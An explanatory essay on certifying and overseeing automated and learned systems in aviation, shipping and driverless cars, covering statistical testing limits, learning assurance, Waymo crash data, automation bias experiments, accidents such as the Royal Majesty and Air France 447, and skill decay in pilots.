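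Slow decisions are an exception. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, but Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day could be tested in about 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second. A program that chooses where to divert might be tested this way, but the testers would need realistic cases and a correct answer for each one. The specialists who judged MYCIN's prescriptions disagreed about the right treatment, and captains would probably disagree about diversions too.

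### Miles without a death

Car makers face the same arithmetic with an easier target, because human drivers have far more fatal accidents than airliners do. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

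This is the minimum, since it assumes that the cars kill nobody. If they do kill people, their makers have to estimate the death rate. The margin of error on a count of *x* deaths is about 1.96/√*x* of the count, so an estimate within 20% requires 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't show that the cars are safe before they go on sale.

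The blog Driverless Future objects that the RAND calculation counts deaths when it should count fatal crashes, since one crash can kill several people. The objection is correct, but the blog's figures show 35,091 deaths in 32,166 crashes, so the correction would raise the required mileage by only about 9%, to roughly 300 million miles.

A bigger weakness in practice is that the calculation treats the machine as unchanged throughout the test. Developers update their software often, and an update that prevents one kind of crash can cause another. Strictly, the count of miles should start again after each update. Nobody does this, because most of the machine stays the same, but it is hard to say how much the earlier miles should count.

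### Arguing from the design

Since tests can't show whether a system is safe enough, regulators ask for an argument based on its design. The engineers list what each system does and work out what would happen if it stopped or did the wrong thing. They grade each failure by its consequences, and the grade determines how rare the failure must be. The FAA also tells them to assume that any single part will fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and to make sure that no such failure is catastrophic.

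That usually means providing a backup, which also makes the system's safety easier to demonstrate. Suppose the main part of a system fails once in a million hours. The backup may have failed earlier without anyone noticing, but regular checks keep the chance of this to one in a thousand. The probability of losing both in any given hour is then a millionth times a thousandth, or one in a billion. Engineers can measure failure rates of one in a thousand or even one in a million, and multiply them to support a claim that no test could establish directly.

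The multiplication is valid only if the two failures have no common cause. The failure of a shared power supply can disable both parts, and so can the weather, as when the vanes froze over Spain. The FAA therefore expects engineers to look for common causes and to keep the main and backup systems separate.

The safety argument also depends on the crew. The FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of pilots' errors. Manufacturers may assume in their analysis that the crew respond correctly to a warning if it is recognisable and the response does not overload them. This is the weakest part of the method, as Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS showed. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to require manufacturers to document pilots' response times more clearly, and the agency included this requirement in its 2024 guidance.

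Backups help less with software, because every copy has the same bugs. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for a complex system and instead allows development assurance, which means controlling how people specify, write and check the system. The accepted standard for software is DO-178, which requires more work as the consequences of a failure get worse. At its strictest level, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They must also trace all code back to a requirement, so that reviewers can spot code that nobody asked for.

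For example, one requirement for the redesigned MCAS might be that it does nothing when the readings from its two vanes differ by more than 5.5 degrees. An inspector can ask to see the lines of code that compare the readings, and the tests with differences just above and just below the limit. If a test fails, a programmer can find the mistake and correct it.

This discipline has a good record, but it does not measure how often the software will fail. It also cannot make up for a bad requirement. Boeing designed the original MCAS to use one vane, so checking the code against the design would not have revealed the problem.

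### Why learned components do not fit

Suppose a company trains a neural network to find the runway in pictures from an aircraft's camera. The company can easily write the overall requirement, such as locating the runway's edges to within a metre from a certain distance. It is harder to write requirements for the network's internal parts. The network contains perhaps millions of numbers, called weights, which the training process adjusted together until the answers were good. Nobody wrote a requirement that a particular weight should be 0.37, and changing that weight might slightly affect the answer for every picture.

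Testing every line of code does not help either. The program that runs a network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so processing a single picture can execute nearly all of its code. The network could pass such a test and still miss wet runways at dusk. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) also concludes that a certification system based on requirements is unsuitable for software based on data.

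The training examples specify much of what a neural network should do, as detailed requirements do for ordinary software. If none of the pictures contains snow, nobody has specified how the network should handle snow, even if the written requirement covers all weathers. Tests on new pictures are useful, but the rule of three applies to them as well. If the network makes no mistakes on 3,000 pictures, the company can claim only that the error rate is below one in a thousand for pictures of the same kind.

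### Learning assurance

EASA addresses this with learning assurance, its equivalent of development assurance for software that learns from data. The developer first describes how people will use the system and sets its operating domain, then defines a narrower set of conditions, called the operational design domain, for the learned component. For the runway finder, these conditions might include the height of the sun, the amount of rain on the lens, the type of runway markings and the angle of approach.

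The developer must then show that the examples match these conditions and cover the domain, keep the test examples separate from the training examples, and record how the network was trained. The developer must also show through further tests that the network works on new examples and behaves the same way after engineers transfer it to the aircraft's computer. No single line of code deals with a low sun and a wet runway, so an inspector can ask for pictures of those conditions and the network's results on them.

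This is a sensible replacement for tracing requirements to code, but it is much weaker. Five conditions with ten grades each make 100,000 combinations, and nobody will collect enough pictures of every one. The list may also leave out the condition that matters. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also criticises EASA for offering only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's use into evidence about its neural networks.

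EASA also asks for explainability, which means giving people usable information about how the system reached its output. Engineers and accident investigators need enough detail to find the cause of an error, and they have time to study it. A pilot has a few seconds, and might do better with an outline of the detected runway drawn over the camera picture. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter rule. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the association considers "black box" systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or track their decisions, and that it sees no reason to accept less control over a system because it is labelled AI. Taken literally, this could exclude most large neural networks, since even their developers often cannot explain their individual decisions.

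Run-time monitoring is probably the most useful safeguard, because it does not require anyone to understand the network. A separate, simpler program checks whether current conditions are inside the domain and whether the network's output is plausible. For example, it could compare the runway the network detects with the aircraft's satellite position and trigger a go-around if the two did not match. Engineers can build this program from written requirements and certify it in the traditional way.

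However, the monitor needs its own source of information, and the aircraft needs something safe to do when the monitor detects a problem. The Delft racing drone flew on with spoiled camera images. A simple check could have detected them, but a drone flying at full speed towards a gate has few safe alternatives, whereas an airliner on approach can usually go around.

### The rules so far

Neither Europe nor the United States yet has a complete set of rules for certifying learned components in aircraft. EASA published its first proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, drafted to match the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers systems that assist people (EASA's Level 1) or work with them (Level 2). Avionics and Testing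 Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* notes that it leaves reinforcement learning, the method used to train the racing drones, for a later extension.

The comment period on the proposal closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general standards to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, the technical guidance that precedes the rules, and took comments on it until 12 August. This version adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which includes rule-based systems like MYCIN) and Level 3 systems. A company that wants to certify a learned controller to operate without human supervision therefore has draft guidance to work from but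 no rule.

The FAA has moved more cautiously. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024, the agency says that AI must be shown to be safe before anyone uses it in aviation. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that learning AI may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety. The distinction is useful because evidence collected before approval can apply fully only to a system that stays the same. The agency also holds the designer and developer responsible for meeting the requirements, "not the AI itself".

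The FAA (2024) lists using existing regulation as far as possible among the principles for the roadmap. Yet the agency's web page on its machine-learning work, *Technical Discipline*, acknowledges that traditional design assurance is not enough for machine-learning systems. The two positions are compatible if the target for catastrophic failures stays the same and only the evidence changes, but the FAA still has to decide what evidence to accept. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project that ended in 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify these systems confidently.

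### What 271 million driverless miles show

Driverless taxis entered service faster than learned components in airliners, so they now have a substantial record. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs them in several US cities, publishes the fullest one. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles.

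Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone (0.67 per million miles against 3.77), 82% fewer in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone. The reduction varies by type of crash, as these figures for crashes with any injury show.

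| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The cars do best where human drivers commonly fail to look or give way. Rear-end collisions make up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and these figures don't show which vehicle hit the other. The results have stayed almost the same as the fleet has grown. Waymo's peer-reviewed analysis of its first 56.7 million miles found reductions of 92% for pedestrians and 96% at intersections.

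The human benchmark comes from police reports and official estimates of the miles people drive. Waymo's researchers left out freeways, where the cars have driven little, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where the cars drive most. They also raised the human figure for injury crashes because, by a national estimate, 32% of these crashes are not reported to police. That estimate may be wrong for these cities, but without the correction the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries include no such correction, so they probably understate the reduction.

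Waymo gives 95% confidence intervals, and for the common types of crash there are enough events to rule out chance. Serious crashes are much rarer. The published percentages imply that Waymo had about three, where human drivers would have had 58. The long-run average for the same distance could reasonably be anywhere from about one to nine, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Figures for individual cities can be much less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two over the same distance, and would have none about 15% of the time.

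Waymo chose the measures, built the benchmark and did the counting. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. To be consistent with police data, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed. If a Waymo car braked suddenly and caused two others to collide, the crash would not appear. Waymo also marks a serious crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report in time, and with a total of three, one or two such cases would matter.

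Another objection is that the average driver is a low standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its injury claims were 92% lower than for all cars and 90% lower than for recent models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference, but nobody has a good figure for how far sober, attentive people drive between crashes. Empty taxis don't explain the difference either. They have no occupants to injure, but their airbags still go off, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

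Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes, and the rule of three supports this. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would fall just short of what Kalra and Paddock require. After one death, the requirement would be about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo reports that its software avoided most of the fatal crashes from one Arizona city that it reconstructed in simulation, but that result depends on how realistic the simulation was.

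This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same city streets. It doesn't cover driving in snow, which is rare in these cities, or other companies' cars. It also came too late to justify putting the cars on the road. For that, Waymo relied, much as an aircraft manufacturer does, on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

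### Signs of a weak safety case

A developer who chooses the benchmark after seeing the results can make almost any machine look good. In US police reports for 2022, human drivers had 1.9 crashes per million miles if each crash counts once, but 3.3 if each vehicle in a crash counts. A fleet with 2.5 crashes per million miles would look worse than human drivers against the first figure and better against the second. The second is the fair comparison, because the fleet's rate also counts vehicles, and a crash with someone else's car adds only one to its total. Waymo publishes its benchmarks before it uses them, and the aviation target was in the regulator's guidance long before anyone applied for approval of a particular aircraft. If a developer announces a benchmark at the same time as it announces that its machine has met it, a regulator should ask which other benchmarks the developer tried.

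An impressive total mileage can make it hard to notice that the miles were easy. According to Waymo's figures, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A car no better than a human driver could therefore appear 70% safer if it drove in Phoenix and its maker compared it with people in San Francisco. Crashes are also more frequent late at night, and Waymo's benchmark does not yet adjust for time of day. In aviation, the equivalent would be to test an automatic landing system mostly in calm air and then seek approval to use it in gusty crosswinds. The evidence should include where and when the machine operated, in enough detail to compare those conditions with the ones it will operate in next.

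Human help can also hide failures. Google's early test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 with trained operators ready to take over. After each takeover, engineers had to work out whether the car would have crashed. Driverless cars can still ask people elsewhere for advice, so their crash figures measure the safety of the car and its helpers together. Such figures are legitimate if the same help will always be available. But a developer who reports the miles and leaves out the takeovers has shown only how safe the car is with an alert person behind the wheel.

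## Keeping a human monitor effective

An alert person behind the wheel can make an unfinished driverless car safe enough to test, but it is hard to stay alert when the car rarely makes a mistake. Pilots and ship's officers have had this problem for decades. Steering and working out positions by hand kept them aware of what the craft was doing. As monitors, they have to notice when a machine goes wrong and take over, sometimes within seconds.

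### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this division of work tends to fail. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about process industries, such as power generation, with some examples from flight decks. Her argument has five main premises:

1. Designers automate the work they can specify. People keep whatever is left, which is mostly watching the machine and dealing with abnormal events.
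2. To deal with an abnormal event, a person needs practised hands, knowledge of how the system behaves and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing.
3. People acquire all of these by controlling the system themselves.
4. Once a machine controls the system, people get much less of this practice and information.
5. People are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens.

Automation therefore leaves people with a job that they could do properly only if they were still controlling the system.

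A human monitor needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time to do this. The operator's skills may also have faded over months or years of watching, yet an emergency demands more skill than normal operation.

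Checking the machine's decisions is difficult too. If a company installed a computer because it decides faster than people and takes more into account, nobody can check each decision as the computer makes it. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and Bainbridge asks how someone whose judgement was not good enough to make the decision is supposed to do that.

The argument is strong for people who only watch, but weaker for those who still do some of the work, because how much practice people lose depends on the design. Airline pilots, for example, still fly the take-off and most landings. Bainbridge also thought machines should handle some failures without a person taking over. If a process is cheap and simple to shut down, she wanted the machine to shut it down automatically, though an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. If a failure develops within seconds, she wanted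 a reliable automatic response, which is roughly what Auto GCAS provides for fighter pilots about to hit the ground.

### Attention and understanding

Monitors can fail in four ways. Their attention can fade. They can be out of the loop, meaning they have not followed events closely enough to take over at once. They can show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong and to miss what it fails to report. They can also mistake the machine's mode, for example believing an autopilot is off when it is on.

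In the 1940s the Royal Air Force worried that its radar operators were missing submarines, so the British psychologist Norman Mackworth measured how attention fades. His volunteers watched a clock hand for two hours and pressed a key whenever it moved two steps at once instead of one. They missed about 16% of these double steps in the first half-hour and over 25% in each half-hour after that. They still caught nearly three-quarters, so Bainbridge goes too far when she cites Mackworth's work to say that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. But the double steps came no more than a few minutes apart, whereas a pilot may wait a whole career for a particular failure.

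A monitor can be alert and still have a poor understanding of the situation. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with an expert system. Its help ranged from none, through recommendations they could accept or reject, to full automation. Then the system failed, and the participants had to decide alone. Those who had understood less of the situation took longer to decide, and understanding was poorest under full automation. Endsley and Kiris attribute this mainly to the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving the answer. If they are right, telling monitors to pay more attention will not be enough.

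A later experiment helps to show which work people should keep. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had thirty people control a simulated system at various levels of automation, with several failures. In normal running, people benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, but they recovered worse after a failure if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves.

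Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 such experiments in 2014 and found the same trade-off. More automation improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when the automation failed, especially once the machine chose what to do as well as analysing information. This supports the advice of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens to be more cautious about automating choices than about automating analysis. However, most of the experiments were short laboratory tasks, so they are weak evidence of how a crew behaves after ten years with the same equipment.

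### Following the aid

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew a simple computer simulation. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons as they passed points on a map, and responded when any of four gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was not.

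Each student dealt with 100 events. The aid, for students who had it, failed to announce six events and gave a false instruction on another six. The table shows the average results.

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses when the aid was right (out of 88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed when the aid was silent (out of 6) | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| False instructions followed (out of 6) | 3.9 | none given |
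| Correct responses overall (out of 100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its false instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. They still did better overall, because the aid was usually right. Whether such an aid is worth having therefore depends on how serious the new errors are. Five more correct responses in a hundred would not justify using it if one of the new errors crashed the aircraft.

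On average, the students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so overrating the aid was not why they followed it. But those who felt they could leave the monitoring to it made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots have made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display gave a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indications would show a real fire. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. Afterwards they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

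Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. Pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the experimenters' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. An airline could therefore not expect much from just telling crews they are responsible.

A more recent experiment suggests that expertise only partly protects people from being misled by a machine's mistakes. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones got about 20% right and the very experienced ones about 45%.

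### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the official US accident report, the cable from the ship's GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes later. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimated position from the ship's speed and heading alone and so ignored wind and current. The receiver, in the chart room behind the main console, chirped for one second and showed "DR" and "SOL" on a screen three inches high. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark.

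The wind and sea pushed the ship sideways at about half a knot, too slowly for anyone to feel. The map on the radar screen showed it on its planned track the whole time. After about 33.5 hours it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officers were relying on an alarm that went off if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres. But when the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, it used the same speed and heading inputs as the autopilot. The two positions agreed almost perfectly, so the failure did not set off the alarm. The officers also plotted a position on the chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver. They must have looked at its screen each time, yet none of them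 noticed that it showed "DR".

They had several other chances to discover the error. A second radio-navigation receiver, which used land-based transmitters, showed the right position. A shallow-water alarm could have warned them perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but somebody had left it on its port setting. On the last evening, the chief officer saw a buoy on radar where he expected the one marking the entrance to the shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck 17 miles to the west, and sun glare kept him from checking by eye.

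The second officer's watch is the clearest case of automation bias. His lookouts reported high red lights, which came from radio towers on Nantucket that ships in the shipping lanes could not normally see. Later they reported blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He also told the master that he had seen the next buoy when he had not, and explained afterwards that the GPS showed the ship on track and that perhaps the radar had failed to pick up the buoy. He discounted outside evidence that conflicted with the map, when he should have used it to check the map.

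The NTSB blamed both the officers and the equipment, which seems right. The equipment doesn't excuse an officer for telling the master about a buoy that nobody had seen. But the GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and the designers had used a one-second chirp to warn of a critical failure.

### Air France 447

The crew of Air France Flight 447 knew at once that something had failed, but had only minutes to work out what. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

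French investigators found that the airspeed readings were wrong for less than a minute. Holding a steady nose angle and thrust setting would probably have kept the aircraft flying until the readings recovered. The pilots could see that the nose was high and, later, that they were losing height at about 10,000 feet a minute. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. But the captain was resting when the autopilot disconnected, and neither copilot had trained for unreliable airspeed at cruising altitude.

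The computers also gave the pilots confusing information. When the speed readings disagreed, the flight-control software changed to a mode without its usual protection against stalling, so pulling back on the stick was no longer safe. The aircraft did not display the angle at which air met the wing, which would have shown the stall directly. Whenever the measured speed was very low, the software treated that angle as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading rose and the warning started again. A pilot could easily conclude that lowering the nose had caused the stall.

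The investigators concluded that the crew never identified the stall. The crew were not actively involved in flying when the automation handed back control, and the equipment then made it harder for them to understand what the aircraft was doing. A longer warning before the handover would have helped, but the probes froze too suddenly for the computers to give one.

### HMNZS Manawanui

The New Zealand navy ship Manawanui was surveying a reef off Samoa on 5 October 2024 when its crew tried to turn away from land, but the ship kept its heading. According to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), the crew did not realise the autopilot was still on. They were trying to steer with the controls for the azimuth thrusters (propellers that swivel to point in any direction). The shipping news site gCaptain reports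 that these controls had no effect while the autopilot was engaged.

The crew decided that the thruster controls had failed. This was a reasonable first guess, since a failed control feels the same as one the autopilot is overriding. But they did not check whether the ship was under manual control. It struck the reef at 11 knots and travelled another 365 metres, grounding several times, according to the NZ Herald. The crew regained full control of the propulsion after ten minutes, when they disengaged the autopilot. All 75 people on board got off safely, and the ship sank the next day.

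The Manawanui's crew were wrong about which system was controlling the ship. They could see the land and were trying to avoid it, so the problem was neither inattention nor too much faith in a display. If the steering control had sounded a warning with the message "autopilot on" when they moved it without effect, they would have had the information they needed.

### False positions from satellites

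The Royal Majesty's receiver marked its position as invalid, but a ship or aircraft can now receive a wrong position that its equipment accepts as valid. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I* (2025) distinguishes jamming, which blocks the satellite signal, from spoofing, which sends false information to the receiver. Spoofing works because the receiver cannot authenticate the faint signal. EASA calls the problem a priority and says it is worst around conflict zones. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and other flight staff, estimated that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day in August 2024, up from 300 in January.

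Jamming is usually easier for a crew to notice than spoofing, because the equipment indicates that it has lost the signal. Crude spoofing is also obvious, since the aircraft suddenly appears to be a hundred miles away. Spoofing is dangerous when the false position moves away from the true one slowly enough for the navigation computer to accept it. The map then looks normal, as it did on the Royal Majesty, and no alarm goes off.

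Spoofing can also cause false alarms. The equipment that warns of high ground compares the aircraft's position with a stored map, so a false position can trigger a "pull up" warning while the aircraft is over the sea. Crews who have heard several false alarms may hesitate when a warning is real.

European rules could make the problem worse by removing an alternative. From June 2030 they will restrict most navigation procedures that rely on ground beacons, in favour of routes based largely on satellites. EASA has concluded that the regulation needs changing, partly to support contingency measures and partly to reduce the harm from restricting conventional landing beams.

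### Why most alarms can be false

An alarm can be accurate and still be wrong most of the times it goes off. Suppose that a dangerous fault occurs on 1 flight in 1,000. An alarm detects 90% of these faults, and goes off on 1% of the flights that have no fault. Out of 100,000 flights, 100 have the fault, and the alarm catches 90 of them. It also goes off on 999 of the other 99,900. Crews therefore hear 1,089 alarms, of which 90, or about 8%, are true. In symbols:

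P(fault | alarm) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.083

A crew that ignored every alarm would be right 11 times out of 12, so pilots who distrust such an alarm understand it quite well. Lecturing them about discipline will not reduce the proportion of false alarms.

Better detection would hardly help. Even if the alarm caught every fault, only 9% of alarms would be true. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of true alarms to 47%. Designers can often do this by making the alarm less sensitive, but then it will miss more faults.

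The alarm's silence, on the other hand, is very good evidence that nothing is wrong. The alarm misses only 10 faults in 98,911 silent flights, or about 1 in 10,000. Crews soon learn to relax when it is silent, and they are nearly always right to do so. The officers of the Royal Majesty treated their position alarm this way.

### What helps

A second, independent source of information helps most. In the example, suppose the crew responds to the alarm by making another check that is just as accurate and whose errors are unrelated to the alarm's. Both will indicate a fault on 81 of the 100 faulty flights and on only about 10 of the others, so when both indicate a fault, it is real about 89% of the time. However, a crew that acts only when both indicate a fault will miss 19 faults instead of 10.

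A check's errors must be unrelated to those of the system it checks. The hourly positions on the Royal Majesty's chart failed as a check because they came from the same GPS receiver that the autopilot used. The land-based radio system would have worked as a check, and the NTSB recommended that the autopilot's makers design it to compare several independent receivers automatically and alert the crew to differences. To detect spoofing, a crew can compare the satellite position with ground beacons, radar or an inertial system that the false signal has not influenced.

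A second person watching the same screen is not necessarily an independent check. In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka compared people working alone with crews of two. The second crew member did not significantly reduce either kind of error, following the aid's false instructions or missing events it failed to announce. Displaying "Verify" with every instruction did not help, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Explaining automation bias to them reduced the number of false instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The result for pairs may not hold for trained airline crews, who divide flying and monitoring by a set procedure.

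Clear displays of the machine's state also help. Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a machine that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late to act. After the Royal Majesty ran aground, the NTSB called for alarms that continue until someone silences them. It also pointed out that officers at the main console could not see which navigation mode was in use.

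A display can show the machine's uncertainty as well as its mode. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested this in 2006 with thirty instructor pilots, who flew a simulator in icing conditions with an aid that advised them how to respond. Half were told only how reliable the aid was overall. The others saw its confidence change from moment to moment, and they stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a wrong first response. This is good evidence for such displays when the aid can detect its own uncertainty, but they offer no protection against a spoofed receiver that reports wrong data with high confidence.

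Giving monitors something to do helps only if the task makes them think about the system. Bainbridge noted that operators who must write a log can copy down numbers without taking them in, and the Royal Majesty's officers did this every hour. Finding the position from a buoy or a radar echo would have been a better task, because the result could have differed from the machine's.

Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1996 that people became better at noticing automation failures after doing the automated task by hand for ten minutes. Bainbridge had suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. Another option is to insert artificial faults to keep people watching, as airports do when they add fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. Bainbridge advised against making the computer itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it.

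Alertness checks have the narrowest use. Many ships must carry an alarm that goes off every few minutes unless the officer on watch presses a button or moves about. If nobody responds, it calls other officers. This is a sensible precaution, since British investigators found in 2004 that a third of the groundings they studied involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night, and an airline pilot left alone in the cockpit could fall asleep too. But pressing a button only shows that someone is awake. The Royal Majesty's second officer, who had slept about seven hours and napped for two before his watch, would have passed every check.

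### What European law will ask of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it safely. The article also names automation bias, which overseers must be able to remain aware of.

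Skitka's results suggest that awareness will help somewhat with false instructions but very little with problems the system fails to report. The duty to make abnormal behaviour noticeable is probably more useful, because the designer can meet it with independent sensors and clear displays. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate verification is important because Skitka's two-person crews worked together and did no better than individuals.

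These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the change took effect on 27 July. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or education, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of products already covered by EU safety law.

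Article 14 will mostly affect aircraft, ships' equipment and cars indirectly, because the Act leaves them to their own safety rules and requires the EU to take the Act's oversight requirements into account when updating those rules. EASA is responsible for much of this work in aviation, and its proposed AI standards are not yet binding. It will also have to adapt the requirement for a safe stop, since an airliner may still have hours to fly after its crew switch off a faulty system over an ocean.

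## Keeping the skill that a takeover needs

Switching off a faulty system over an ocean helps only if the crew can fly the rest of the way without it. A captain who spent years flying by hand before moving to a highly automated aircraft can probably still fly that way today. After five more years of supervising the automation, the same captain may be slower and less accurate, and a younger colleague who trained on automated aircraft may never have had the skill. Bainbridge predicted this problem in 1983. It is hard to anticipate because nobody needs the skill while the equipment works.

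### What pilots lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. In the hardest condition, the pilots steered by hand using basic instruments. The researchers counted the tasks in which a pilot strayed significantly from the correct speed, height or course.

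The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that they had more trouble with the thinking that goes with hand-flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a mental picture of the flight and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". On an ordinary flight, the map display does this for them. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep this ability better if they stay actively engaged while supervising the automation. However, the study tested its 16 pilots only once, so it cannot show how much ability any of them had lost.

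In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. They performed below the standard for the US airline transport pilot's certificate on all five. Anyone who holds that certificate once met the standard, so the result suggests that their skills had declined. The pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill.

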